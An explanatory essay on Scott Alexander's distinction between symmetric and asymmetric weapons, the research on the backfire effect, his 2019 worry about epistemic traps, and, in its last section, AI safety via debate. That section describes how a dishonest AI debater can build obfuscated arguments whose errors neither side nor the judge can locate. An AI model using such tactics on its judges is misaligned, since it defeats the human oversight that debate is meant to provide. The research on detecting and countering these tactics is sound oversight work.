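# Symmetric and asymmetric weapons: Scott Alexander's "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons"

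## The 2017 essay and its argument

A symmetric weapon is a means of winning a dispute that works equally well whether or not its user is right. Violence is the clearest example, since being right doesn't make a punch land harder. An asymmetric weapon works better for the side that is right. If two people disagree about a sum and go through the arithmetic together, the one with the correct total will usually win, even if the other is louder or more likeable. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2017) used the distinction to defend reasoned debate when many writers were giving up on it. *Asymmetric Weapons* (Ravid, 2021), an entry in the reference pages of the discussion forum LessWrong, credits him with introducing the term.

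### The occasion

Alexander was answering two articles from March 2017, both written in the aftermath of the British vote to leave the European Union and the election of Donald Trump. In *The Problem With Facts*, the economics writer Tim Harford (2017) used the American tobacco industry as his main example. Starting in 1953, the industry held off regulation for decades by creating doubt about the link between smoking and cancer and by funding research into almost anything except tobacco. Harford gave three reasons why facts fail to persuade people in such disputes: a simple falsehood is easier to remember than its rebuttal, facts are often boring, and people may hold more firmly to their beliefs when a fact threatens them. He tentatively proposed curiosity as a remedy, citing research in which scientifically curious people were less prone to politically motivated reasoning. He wanted journalists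 to make the public curious, partly through human stories about how science works.

Nathan Robinson wrote the other article, Current Affairs' *“Debate” Versus Persuasion* (2017), for readers on the American left. Some of them had concluded that nobody can debate a fascist and that force was the only option left. Robinson thought they had given up on words too soon. He argued that "Purely Logical Debate", the exchange of facts and syllogisms, had failed, and that the left should turn to rhetoric in Aristotle's full sense, which adds emotion and the speaker's character to logic. He also thought a speaker should try to persuade the audience instead of the opponent, who would never change their mind.

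Alexander calls both articles generally good but criticizes what they have in common. Harford uses facts to persuade his readers that facts do not persuade, though Alexander allows that he was probably exaggerating. Alexander's more serious objection is that anyone can use the proposed remedies. The National Institutes of Health can film a smoker dying of lung cancer, but a tobacco company can film a man who got cancer from asbestos and was saved by tobacco-funded research. If the film-makers are equally good, Alexander expects the films to be equally convincing, whatever the facts are. He suspects that both articles rest on the assumption that an informed minority already has the truth and needs only a better way to transmit it, but nearly everyone believes they belong to that minority. He compares the result to a classroom where every pupil thinks he is the teacher and somebody responds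 to terrible test scores by proposing a more engaging curriculum.

### What Alexander means by debate

His reply to Robinson was that the country had just been through a bitter election with almost no debate in it. For an exchange to count, he set five minimum conditions:

1. Two people with opposing views talk to each other, in speech or writing, and each listens. An article aimed at the other camp does not qualify.
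2. Both have chosen to be there and hope to get something out of it.
3. Both treat the other as an intellectual equal, avoid personal attacks and accept that they may be the one who is mistaken.
4. No audience is keeping score, and the two can stop to look things up.
5. Both agree on what the question is and stay on it.

Alexander then searched the web for examples of people debating Trump supporters. He found a shouting match at what looked like a rally, a podcaster gloating over the discomfort of the people he had cornered, and a magazine's guide to turning a Trump voter's patriotism against him. The failure of exchanges like these is not evidence about exchanges that meet the conditions, and this point holds even though three search results are not a representative sample. His evidence that debate can persuade people is weaker. After he published a case against Trump on his blog, some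 Trump supporters wrote that it had moved them a little, and two readers who leaned toward Hillary Clinton said that the replies had nearly won them over to Trump. But people who choose to read a long political essay and then comment on it are not typical voters.

He offers two working models of what he has in mind. One is cognitive psychotherapy, which he practices himself. Suppose a patient believes that everyone hates her and her therapist doubts it. Simply contradicting her doesn't help, so they examine the evidence together and sometimes agree on a test. For example, she might write down how she expects her boyfriend to answer, then ask him whether he hates her. Her belief weakens gradually over months. Occasionally the therapist finds that the patient was right, and they work on her social skills instead.

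The other model is the adversarial collaboration, a study that researchers who disagree design and run together. Alexander's example comes from political science. Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, reported that correcting a false belief can strengthen it. Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the same effect on a much larger scale and hardly found it. The four then worked together on a new study instead of arguing in public. By Alexander's account, all of them had a say in the methods and each checked the results. He wanted journalists to do the same. For example, two writers at Vox and National Review who had recently quarrelled over gun statistics could have written a single article containing only what both accepted, and published it in both places.

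### The central argument

Alexander still has to explain why anyone should bother with debate when rhetoric, films and violence are quicker, more fun and effective on nearly everybody. His answer is the asymmetry, and he argues for it in four steps.

Alexander starts from the claim that logic "can only prove things that are true", at least when people do it properly. This is too strong if taken strictly, because a valid argument from false premises can reach a false conclusion. But Alexander means more than deduction. He says that when everyone is intelligent and charitable, the side that is right will be able to present better evidence, more experts and more compelling moral principles. More facts support a true claim than a false one, and careful discussion brings them out.

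Alexander then argues that rhetoric and violence do not inherently favor the better side. Martin Luther King and Hitler both moved crowds with rhetoric. In the case of violence, Alexander considers the objection that the better cause attracts more people and so has the bigger army. He grants that it may, but credits persuasion for the larger numbers. Antifascists outnumber fascists, he argues, because most people at some point judged fascism on its merits and rejected it. Violence only makes use of those numbers, and any advantage it adds goes to whoever is more ruthless.

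A side that relies on symmetric weapons therefore wins for reasons unrelated to being right, such as the left having Obama one year or the right having Reagan in another. Alexander writes that "the best you can hope for is to win by coincidence", and he puts the long-run success rate at 50%. That figure assumes that neither side is richer or more talented, which is often false. The argument doesn't depend on the figure, though, because money and talent don't show who is right either.

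Finally, Alexander argues that victories by coincidence go back and forth and leave the parties roughly where they began, while a method that gives the truth even a slight edge pushes in one direction, so its effects can build up. He therefore regards the slow work of improving debate as the only long-term solution. He adds that small gains can matter sooner than one might think. By his reckoning, convincing 2% of people would have reversed three of the previous four American presidential elections.

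Alexander gives no formula, but his distinction is easy to state as one. Call the difference a method's truth advantage:

truth advantage = P(persuaded | claim true) − P(persuaded | claim false)

The first term is the probability that an advocate using the method persuades the audience when the claim is true, and the second is the same probability when the claim is false. For a symmetric weapon the difference is zero. Suppose a lavish documentary persuades 70% of its viewers whether its thesis is true or false, while an hour of patient discussion persuades 20% of listeners when the claim is true and 10% when it is false. The documentary is by far the stronger weapon but has no truth advantage, while the discussion has an advantage of ten percentage points. The measure is negative for a method that favors falsehood, and Alexander comes close to describing one when he remarks that violence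 rewards the ruthless.

### What he concedes

Alexander thinks people should use symmetric weapons, if only because their opponents will. He writes that if he had met Stalin while carrying a gun, he would have fired without worrying that only chance had put the gun in his hand rather than Stalin's. But he objects to mistaking symmetric weapons for a long-term plan.

Alexander also acknowledges that debate reaches one person at a time, works only on people already willing to argue in good faith, and usually changes their minds only partly. He hopes that the people most open to argument are also unusually influential, such as scientists, writers and community leaders, so that persuading a few of them would influence many others. He says this in parentheses and cites no evidence for it.

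Alexander's largest concession is that the asymmetry holds under ideal conditions, which by his own account "may or may not ever happen in real life". He has therefore argued that truth has an advantage in a rather demanding kind of conversation. His argument leaves open the empirical question of how much of that advantage remains when the participants are tired, partisan or unequal in skill. He revised part of his position in 2019.

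### Why opponents would help

Alexander argues that if a method favors the truth, even people who are wrong will help build it rather than sabotage it. They generally think they are right, so they expect to win by it. An opponent who heckles a speech or tries to ban a film may still put real effort into a fair procedure for settling the question.

He illustrates this with a parable. Sally is a psychiatrist whose patient believes that he is the psychiatrist and Sally the patient. She cannot force treatment on him, because he is a powerful politician and might have her committed instead. So she proposes that they both take the same medication. The patient agrees because he thinks this is a clever way to get Sally to take her pills. The drug works, and Alexander says that half the time the patient recovers and the other half Sally does.

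The second ending shows that Sally's certainty was no evidence about which of the two was deluded, since she felt just as certain in both versions. The bargain was still a good one for her either way, provided she cared more about being sane than about having been right. It also depends on both parties being sincere, so the parable covers a smoker who honestly believes that cigarettes are safe but not the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. Harford quotes a 1969 company memo containing the line "Doubt is our product". People who write such memos do not expect to win a fair test and have no reason to help arrange one.

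### Truth as a weak signal

Alexander argues that although Sally cannot trust her own certainty, her mind can still detect truth, if only slightly better than chance. He compares the mind to a gravitational wave detector that should be in a shielded cavern but is instead on an erupting volcano in a hurricane. Study and practice remove some of the disturbance, but removing the rest requires many observers. If a thousand trustworthy people take readings at different places in the storm, the gusts cancel out and the average begins to show a signal.

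A calculation that is not Alexander's own illustrates how much a slight tendency to be right could achieve across many people. In it, each judge is right 51% of the time on a yes-or-no question, independently of the others, and the majority decides. Among 1,001 judges, the expected number of correct votes is about 510.5, ten more than half. Chance typically moves the total by about 16 votes in either direction, so the majority is right only about 74% of the time. Among 10,001 judges, the expected lead over half grows to 100 votes, while the typical chance variation grows only to about 50, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. This is a case of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting.

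The majority's advantage depends on the judges being independent. Suppose that a common influence, such as a newspaper they all read, raises every judge's accuracy to 56% on half of the questions and lowers it to 46% on the other half. Each judge is still right 51% of the time on average. But the majority of 10,001 is almost certainly right on the first half and almost certainly wrong on the second, so it is right about 50% of the time, slightly less often than a single judge, and adding more judges doesn't help. In Alexander's image, the observers are independent because they stand in different parts of the hurricane, but real political opinions tend to come in blocs.

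### The backfire effect

Alexander's argument requires that evidence move people at least a little toward the truth. A well-known finding, called the backfire effect, suggested that correcting a false claim can make people believe it more firmly. If corrections usually did this, they would favor falsehood over truth, so Alexander spent part of his essay disputing the finding.

The original evidence was slight. In the autumn of 2005, Nyhan and Reifler gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock news story in which President Bush spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students read a version with a correction, which described the Duelfer Report's finding that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the invasion. Among conservatives, 32% of those who read the story without the correction agreed that Iraq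 had possessed such weapons, compared with 64% of those who read it with the correction. Only 33 of the students were conservatives, so a handful of answers account for the doubling. When the same researchers ran a simplified version the following spring, the correction made conservatives' beliefs more accurate.

Alexander wrote that the original study had "failed to replicate". That is roughly right, though the draft available to him was less clear-cut. In that draft, which Wood and Porter discussed in an interview with the journalism institute Poynter (2016), they showed 8,100 people corrections on 36 issues. They chose the most heated claims they could find because they expected to see backfire, but they saw it only on Iraq's weapons, the subject of the original experiment. Even there, the effect vanished once they simplified the survey question. The final version covered 52 issues with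 more than 10,100 people and reported no backfire.

Harford had cited a different experiment, on vaccines. Parents who read a correction became less likely to believe that a vaccine causes autism, but those already wary of vaccines became less willing to vaccinate. Alexander treats this as a slight extension of the first study. The difference is larger than he suggests, because the backfire was in what parents intended to do, and a failure to find backfire in beliefs does not contradict that result.

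The collaboration that Alexander admired was unfinished when he wrote. Nyhan (2016) had announced in November, in *New NYT*, a note on his website about a newspaper column, that "the four of us" were testing corrections during the election campaign. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2017) went online in July, about three months after the essay. One experiment, with samples of 1,203 and 2,983 people, tested a fact-check of Trump's suggestion that crime was rising. On a five-point scale where higher numbers meant a greater perceived rise, Trump supporters in the smaller sample averaged 4.17 without the fact-check and 3.31 with it. The average still fell to 3.62 when the article included a rebuttal from Trump's campaign chairman. In a second experiment, on the night of a presidential debate, a correction about unemployment also brought Trump supporters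 closer to the facts.

Neither experiment found any measurable change in how people felt about Trump or how they meant to vote. The results are encouraging for Alexander because facts clearly changed beliefs, but awkward because his remark about flipping elections requires facts to change votes. He could fairly answer that a fact-check is a one-way message that meets hardly any of his five conditions, so its failure to change votes is weak evidence about what a real debate would do.

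Later reviews support the same reading. Nyhan (2021), in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, reports that backfire appeared in two of his and Reifler's five original experiments and calls it "extremely rare in practice". Coppock et al. (2023) treat it as established that fact-checks make beliefs more accurate, that the gain fades with time, and that any effect on attitudes toward the politician is minuscule at best. Nyhan attributes the persistence of false beliefs largely to that fading and to a steady supply of contrary messages from politicians and friendly media. For example, belief that Barack Obama was born in the United States rose when he released his full birth certificate in April 2011, but it had returned to its earlier level by 2012. Corrections also rarely reach the people who need them. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of the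 Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

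## Objections, and Alexander's own revision in 2019

Readers who accept that facts can change beliefs may still doubt the distinction between symmetric and asymmetric weapons. Some have objected to its wording and others to its substance. Alexander also came to think that reasoned debate sometimes favors the side that is wrong.

### Who the good guys are

Alexander describes an asymmetric weapon as one that is "stronger in the hands of the good guys". This description conflates being right about the question, being morally good, and being on the speaker's own side. People often have one of these qualities without the others. For example, a tobacco company's chemist may be right about asbestos, and a kind and honest parent may be wrong about vaccines. One commenter on the forum LessWrong complained that good and bad depend on who is talking, since one person's terrorist is another's freedom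 fighter, while right and wrong ought to be more universal. Another took Alexander to mean "truth-asymmetric" weapons and wished for better terminology.

The argument needs only the first meaning. Alexander more or less accepted this in June 2019 in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*, which describes the good guys as the people "who are right". But the narrower claim doesn't by itself support another claim in that essay, that asymmetric weapons are the only way, apart from coincidence, to make lasting moral progress. A method that favors truth can produce moral progress only if people can be right or wrong about moral questions, or at least share enough moral premises for the facts to settle their dispute. His example of popular reasoning (fascists kill people, killing people is wrong, so fascism is wrong) works on anyone who accepts the second step. People can also use accurate beliefs for bad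 ends, as when a poisoner knows the correct dose.

### Weapons that favor something other than truth

Ravid's entry on the term repeats a warning from Davis Kingsley's *Asymmetric Weapons Aren't Always on Your Side*, posted on LessWrong in June 2019. Kingsley pointed out that most ways of settling a dispute favor somebody. Violence favors the strong, shouting favors the loud, and television advertising favors the rich. Slow procedures favor people with free time, and rules against displays of emotion favor people who stay calm easily. Choosing a method that favors you is sound strategy, so people push for whatever suits them, often without noticing. Kingsley welcomed methods that favor truth, but expected at least as many people to promote methods that favor error or fashion.

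One commenter fairly replied that Alexander had singled out the asymmetry toward truth and had never denied that there were others. A method can favor the rich and still favor the truth, provided the rich are not wrong more often than everyone else. Kingsley's point about incentives is harder to answer. Alexander expected opponents to help build a fair procedure because each expects to win by it, but people who expect to win a fair debate may expect to win more easily in one slanted in their favor. Alexander's own five conditions for debate also favor calm, articulate people with an hour to spare, who have a motive to recommend those conditions whether or not their own views are right.

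The commenters argued mostly about violence. Alexander had called it symmetric, while adding that it gives an edge to the ruthless. Kingsley went further, saying that it favors the bad because fascists are better at it than their opponents. One reader objected that fascists lost the most violent conflict in history. Kingsley's side answered that defeating them took a war of unprecedented scale, as well as American industry and Soviet manpower. The critics thought this proved their point. They argued that the winners' advantages were not accidental, because industry comes from productive cooperation and a large army comes from a system that enough people are willing to fight for. Another critic said that conquerors have overrun most places on earth more than once, so goodness should have disappeared by now if violence worked against it.

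The reply about cooperation adds to Alexander's account, which credited the better side's numbers to persuasion. But people can also cooperate very effectively for bad ends. A commenter noted that American industrial power depended partly on the invasion of Native American land, which itself took considerable coordination. And Stalin, whom Alexander had said he would shoot on sight, commanded the Soviet manpower. Organization wins wars, but it is only loosely related to decency and even less to being right about a disputed question, so it is still reasonable to call violence "symmetric" with respect to truth.

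### Epistemic traps

Alexander's own doubts went deeper, because they were about reason itself. They came from reading *The Secret of Our Success*, in which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe most of their know-how to culture. In *Book Review: The Secret Of Our Success* (2019), Alexander describes how much a hunter in Tierra del Fuego has to know to make an arrow, including which animal's sinews will hold the feathers on. He concludes that no clever individual reasoned this out, because if one had, clever European explorers could have done so too. The methods accumulated over generations, and the people who used them could not necessarily say why they worked.

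Two days after the review, in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*, Alexander asked what happens when people with sound but unexplained habits meet someone who is good at arguing. He still supposed that unlimited intelligence, evidence and time would lead to the truth, but this does not mean that more effort always brings people closer to it. If the easy arguments on a subject mostly point one way and the hard arguments mostly point the other, an honest student will change sides at least once before getting it right. In the worst cases, which Alexander calls "epistemic traps", further study makes people more wrong up to a turning point that perhaps nobody has reached yet.

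A toy example, which is not Alexander's, shows the mechanism. Suppose ten equally weighty arguments bear on a question. Three favor the wrong answer and take five minutes each to understand, while seven favor the right answer and take a week each. A person who studies the question for an afternoon has time to understand only the three misleading arguments, so honest argument leaves them further from the truth than if they had never looked. They need four more weeks of study before they understand more arguments for the right answer than for the wrong one.

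Alexander's first illustration is his own changing opinion of the minimum wage. At fifteen he thought it obviously helped the poor, because it gave them money. At twenty, having learned some economics, he thought it obviously hurt them by destroying jobs. At twenty-five he favored it again, having read a couple of studies that found no job losses. By thirty he knew of a meta-analysis of 64 studies that showed no harm, a review of more than a hundred that showed a lot of harm, and two surveys of economists with opposite results, and he was "hopelessly confused". He admits that the sequence partly reflects which arguments he happened to hear first. It also cannot show that he was ever in a trap, since he does not know which of his opinions was correct.

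He then turns to habits that people cannot justify. Alexander hates making phone calls and has never been able to explain why. His parents reasoned with him instead of ordering him to make them, won the argument, and made his life worse. Similarly, he says, a psychiatrist can easily get an autistic patient to admit that stimming (repetitive movements such as flapping the hands) does more harm than good, but the patient then finds another psychiatrist and keeps stimming. Alexander calls such behavior "illegible", a word he borrows from the book *Seeing Like a State*, meaning that it has reasons the person cannot put into words. He thinks good explanations often exist, including neurological ones for stimming, but considers it unreasonable to expect most people to know them.

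These cases are convincing, but they may count more against a narrow kind of argument than against reason. "I have tried it and I feel awful" is evidence, even from someone who cannot explain the feeling. It would have counted under Alexander's earlier model of good debate, in which a therapist and patient agree on a test. His parents, for example, could have proposed a month without phone calls to see what went wrong.

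As an example from politics, Alexander uses a policy he supports, raising the salaries of members of Congress and cabinet secretaries fivefold, to $1 million a year. He estimates that this would cost $2 per person in taxes. If higher pay attracted people whose decisions about trillions of dollars were even 1% better, the raise would pay for itself hundreds of times over. Yet he expects he would be "demolished" if he argued for this on Twitter or daytime television, where an opponent would only need to mention starving single mothers and millionaires. In polling he cites, only 9% of Americans thought members of Congress should earn more. He suspects that their pay stays as high as it is partly because the subject rarely comes up, and that more debate would make the policy worse unless participants also took more time and care.

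The benefit in this example is hypothetical, and Alexander gives no evidence that higher pay would improve decisions. Twitter and daytime television fail nearly all of his five conditions, so his original argument did not imply that truth would win there. British socialism is a more serious test, because the people he believes went wrong were thinking carefully.

Alexander says that in Britain around 1900, the more intelligent people were, and the more economics and social science they knew, the more likely they were to be socialists. He quotes the socialist leader Edward Pease, who wrote that socialism succeeded "because it is common sense" and that nobody still seriously defended the waste of competition. Working conditions were terrible, the best economic arguments against central planning would not appear for another quarter of a century, and the Bolshevik Revolution had not yet happened.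 Large parts of the poor and middle classes opposed communism anyway, for reasons like king, country, God and tradition. Alexander thinks these opponents were right and the intellectuals wrong. He cannot tell whether they were right by luck or because cultural evolution had given society a defense that its members did not understand.

The example depends on Alexander's view of socialism, as he half concedes by telling communist readers to think of another one. It also conflates communism with what Pease was asking for, which was public control of industry and protection against sickness and old age. Britain later adopted a good deal of both without becoming communist, so the intellectuals may have been right about them before everybody else. And by Alexander's own account, economic theory and experience eventually supplied the missing arguments, so the case fits his old belief that reason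 prevails in the long run.

Even so, the revision weakens the most important part of the 2017 argument, the claim that a slight edge for truth builds up over time and across many people. A slight edge for error also builds up this way. In the earlier calculation with 10,001 independent judges, lowering each one's accuracy from 51% to 49% leaves the majority right only about 2% of the time. More participants and more debate help only on questions where people have already got past the trap, and they may be unable to tell whether they have.

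Alexander's remedies are modest, and he calls the general advice to think carefully before changing anything "maximally-weaselly". He recommends trying to understand a tradition before abolishing it, a rule known as Chesterton's fence. He wants people to tolerate others' harmless behavior even when they cannot explain it, without assuming bad motives, and he wants governments to try reforms on a small scale first. He also thinks unpopular ideas should have some time free from attack, because the theory that the earth goes round the sun at first explained less than its rival and needed time to develop. He asks for sympathy even toward people who defend bad traditions, since humans evolved to hold on to traditions. But he still wants to improve gradually on obsolete traditions, and he warns that a tradition's survival is no evidence that it is ethical, since a practice such as eating meat may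 have spread because it supplied calories.

He denies that any of this renounces rationality. Questioning tradition is a tradition some five hundred years old, and a very successful one. He sees rationality as the art of reasoning correctly, which includes knowing when being unable to explain something is weak evidence against it. However much weight people give to their own judgment, they will do better if it is more accurate. A note at the top of the Slate Star Codex essay gives a small example of the problem. After many objections, Alexander deleted a section that he still thought was probably correct, because he could not prove it well enough.

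### What logic guarantees

There is another difficulty, besides traps, with the claim that logic, done right, proves only true things. nLab's *logic*, an entry in an online mathematics reference, defines deduction as moving from premises to a conclusion so that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The definition doesn't require the premises to be true. Suppose someone argues that any habit millions of people survive for a year is harmless, that millions of people survive a year of smoking, and that smoking is therefore harmless. This valid argument reaches a false conclusion because its first premise is false.

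Sometimes there is no single correct set of premises. A logic text from UT Austin gives the example of Euclid's parallel postulate, which says that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point not on it. Geometries based on competing postulates can be useful in different contexts. Political opponents who weigh liberty and equality differently are in a somewhat similar position, and they may still disagree even if both reason flawlessly.

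True premises can also mislead if an advocate picks only the ones that help their case. Alexander notes that the tobacco industry's research into other causes of disease was accurate. Suppose 100 sound studies look for a real danger and 80 of them detect it. An advocate who describes only the other 20 tells no lies, but an audience that has never heard of the 80 will think none of the studies found the danger. This is a form of paltering, or misleading someone with true statements.

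The best reply is that an opponent in a debate can bring up the other 80 studies. In The Argument's *Who is arguing for?*, a former college debater accepts that a large language model can produce a cogent case for almost any position, but says it can do so only "in a vacuum". In a debate, the case has to survive the best available counter-argument before an audience that can compare the two. This is a good answer when the opponent knows about the missing studies and the audience can follow the dispute over them.

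*Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an older essay that Alexander reposted in June 2019 as the first of the series, deals with audiences that cannot tell true arguments from false ones. It argues that if both sound equally convincing to a listener, the listener should ignore how convincing an argument is, because that is no evidence of its truth. A viewer who began at even odds and was convinced by the documentary that is equally persuasive whether its thesis is true or false should still be at 50%. After the discussion that is twice as persuasive for true claims, a convinced listener should move from 50% to about 67%. Alexander trusts his own reason in most matters, but not against famously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks that uneducated people are often right not to let anyone argue them into anything. So whether debate is an asymmetric weapon depends partly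 on the listener.

### Whether to use rhetoric anyway

Alexander's critics had long accused him of choosing to lose. *In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization* (2014) begins with one of them, who found it sad that people whose slogan was "rationality is winning" complained about losing instead of copying the winners' tactics. The 2017 essay does not recommend that kind of restraint, which puts the party that is right at a disadvantage. Suppose that skilled rhetoric wins either party ten voters in a hundred, and that better evidence wins three more for the party that is right. That party finishes three voters ahead if both use rhetoric, but seven behind if it alone gives rhetoric up.

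In the LessWrong comments on *Is Rhetoric Worth Learning*, one participant worried about an arms race in which everyone has to master every symmetric weapon before the asymmetric ones make any difference. Another hoped that a community could agree not to start one, though only in restricted circles and among people who sincerely believed they were right. Restraint by one side is not enough. In court, for example, if a defendant gives up his lawyer, or the lawyer argues less well than she could, the other side wins and justice is no better served.

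Others in the discussion doubted that rhetoric is a single thing. One separated the skill of pooling evidence, where either party may change their mind, from the skill of getting agreement regardless of merit. Another suggested asking whether a technique would help just as much if the speaker's point were invalid. Making an argument's structure clear would not, because it exposes bad arguments, but tone and posture would. Vivid examples could go either way, since they can draw attention to the crux or away from it. The test is useful because it applies to each technique separately, and it implies that Alexander was too quick to classify all rhetoric as symmetric.

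The post makes a more practical case. A plan fails if it is wrong or if nobody can be brought to support it, and working out the right plan usually takes several people who have to explain themselves to one another. A commenter who returned to the post three years later said it was a mistake to complain that time spent on rhetoric is taken from the pursuit of truth. But practice in winning can teach bad habits. A former university debater, who used to get fifteen minutes to prepare for a side he had not chosen, warned that debaters may become too good at building plausible cases for any conclusion. A veteran of mock trials recalled that volunteer judges favored whoever required the least thought from them.

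### Later uses of the distinction

In a comment on Alexander's 2017 essay, Dan from CFAR (the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills) calls the distinction between symmetric and asymmetric weapons one of the main frameworks he uses to think about rationality. For him, a rationality technique helps a person get more done when getting more done is a good idea, while a productivity hack helps whether or not it is. A trick for writing faster, for instance, speeds up a worthless report as much as a valuable one, but asking what would show a plan to be mistaken mainly helps good plans. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Rationalist Discourse Is Like Physicist Motors*, thought the same framing could guard against the temptation to stretch the word "rationality" to cover any goal one approves of.

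*Asymmetric institution*, an entry on a personal wiki, extends the distinction from individuals to organizations. An asymmetric institution gives influence only to people or claims with a particular property, and limits what anyone can do with that influence. Science rewards researchers whose results other people can reproduce. The charity evaluator GiveWell gains influence by recommending charities, but it can recommend only those whose methods perform well in randomized controlled trials. Wikipedia requires reliable sources. Because rules like these bind everyone who takes part, nobody has to disarm alone, which partly answers the worry about an arms race.

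Asymmetric weapons are only as good as the property they select for. A sourcing rule favors claims published by reputable sources, so it excludes unpublished true claims along with false ones. The wiki entry adds that such institutions can become corrupt, and that people may keep trusting them on subjects outside their expertise. Betting transfers money to people with better judgment, but a gambler with a good record can stop betting and then say whatever he likes.

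## AI debate as a test of whether argument favors the honest side, 2018 to 2026

AI researchers have a practical reason to ask whether argument favors truth. Developers often train a model by rewarding the answers that people prefer, but this stops working when people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot fully check themselves. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a method that works as follows:

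1. Two AI systems see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements for their own answer and against the other's.
3. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, over many questions.

Debaters are rewarded for winning, so the method is useful only if honest answers win more often than false ones. If falsehoods won equally often, training would just produce skilled rhetoricians. Irving and colleagues therefore rest the proposal on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In Alexander's terms, this would make debate an asymmetric weapon that favors truth. The proposal did not come from Alexander's essay, since they report that they found debate while trying to understand amplification, another proposed training method.

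They also expect more from argument than Alexander did. His five conditions call for two sincere people with no audience keeping score, while AI debaters compete to win before a judge who picks the winner. If the honest side still wins, the advantage of truth does not depend on good faith. But Harford's point that a simple falsehood is easier to remember than its rebuttal is a reason to doubt that it will.

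### Narrowing a lie to one step

Irving and colleagues illustrate their claim by counting primes. In a smaller version of their example, Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Bob objects, so Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. She claims four from 1 to 8, which is right, and three from 9 to 16, which is one too many. Bob disputes the second count, so she claims one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. He disputes the two, so she claims one among 13 and 14 and one among 15 and 16. He disputes the last claim, so Alice has to name the prime, and she names 15. The judge divides 15 by 3 and sees that it isn't prime, so Bob wins.

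The judge only had to check that Alice's figures added up and then test whether one number was prime, without counting all the primes. Narrowing a range of a million down to one number would take about twenty halvings. Alice could choose where to put the extra prime, but she had to include it somewhere in her figures. If she had given the correct count of six, Bob would have had no false claim to point to.

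Irving and colleagues prove that a judge capable only of quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE by watching a debate of reasonable length. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Alone, the judge could settle only problems that are quick to solve, and with a single adviser, only those with answers that are quick to check. The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge makes no mistake in the final check. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and worry that human judges may believe whatever they want to hear.

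"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) also reports a small experiment with handwritten digits. Two programs saw an image and argued for different digits by revealing a few pixels to a judge, which was also a program. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time, even against whichever false digit worked best. Part of this advantage came from the judge seeing real evidence, since neither side could fake a pixel. The honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance.

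### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob won the argument about primes because he could count them himself and so knew which half to dispute. In the debates that Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe in *Debate update*, the honest debater sometimes didn't know what to dispute. They ran debates on physics questions with people as debaters and judges, and found remedies for several dishonest tactics, such as evasion and ambiguity. They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither can locate the error.

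Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number that mathematicians know is not prime, although its factors are extremely hard to find. A dishonest debater says that it has no prime factors and splits the claim into two parts, that there are none below some number X and that there are none above it. The honest debater knows that one part is false but cannot say which without coming closer to factoring the number. The dishonest debater can then say that the honest side's proof must also contain an error somewhere.

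Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would succeed, because the two arguments look so different. But for every physics question they were studying, they could construct a dishonest argument that they could not distinguish from an honest one. To do this, they support the false answer with a claim that has about an even chance of being true, then support that claim with another of the same kind, and so on. After enough steps, even the dishonest debater doesn't know where the error is. An opponent could still refute the argument in principle, but that would take far more work than making it.

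In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues propose a protocol that does not require the honest side to find the flaw in an argument. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover has hidden an error that neither side can find, the estimator can assign low probabilities, and the prover cannot show that any particular one is unreasonable.

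Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for problems that break down in this way, an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power. An honest prover can win too, but only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion still holds when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. Suppose an argument needs a hundred independent steps to be true. If each step is 99.9% certain, the conclusion is about 90% likely, but if each is 99% certain, only about 37%. A slightly pessimistic estimator can defeat such an argument even when the argument is correct. The protocol therefore rejects some truths in order to keep out falsehoods. A preprint of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem, which three of the co-authors have since corrected.

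### Judges who cannot see the evidence

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the most encouraging early experiment. Two language models read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story but saw three rounds of argument, with a label on every quotation that really appeared in the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Model judges reached 76%, compared with 48%.

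Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one a judge would probably find most convincing. In a tournament among 20 debaters, they did better when defending the right answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive, which made the judges more accurate. If persuasiveness were only rhetoric, both sides should have gained equally.

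Much of the improvement probably came from the judge's access to evidence, since the true answer is more likely to have a passage that supports it. In a comparison called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was correct half the time, and could use the same kind of quotations. Human judges reached 78% accuracy this way, so having an opponent added ten points. Without an opponent, model judges also became less accurate as the advocate became more persuasive.

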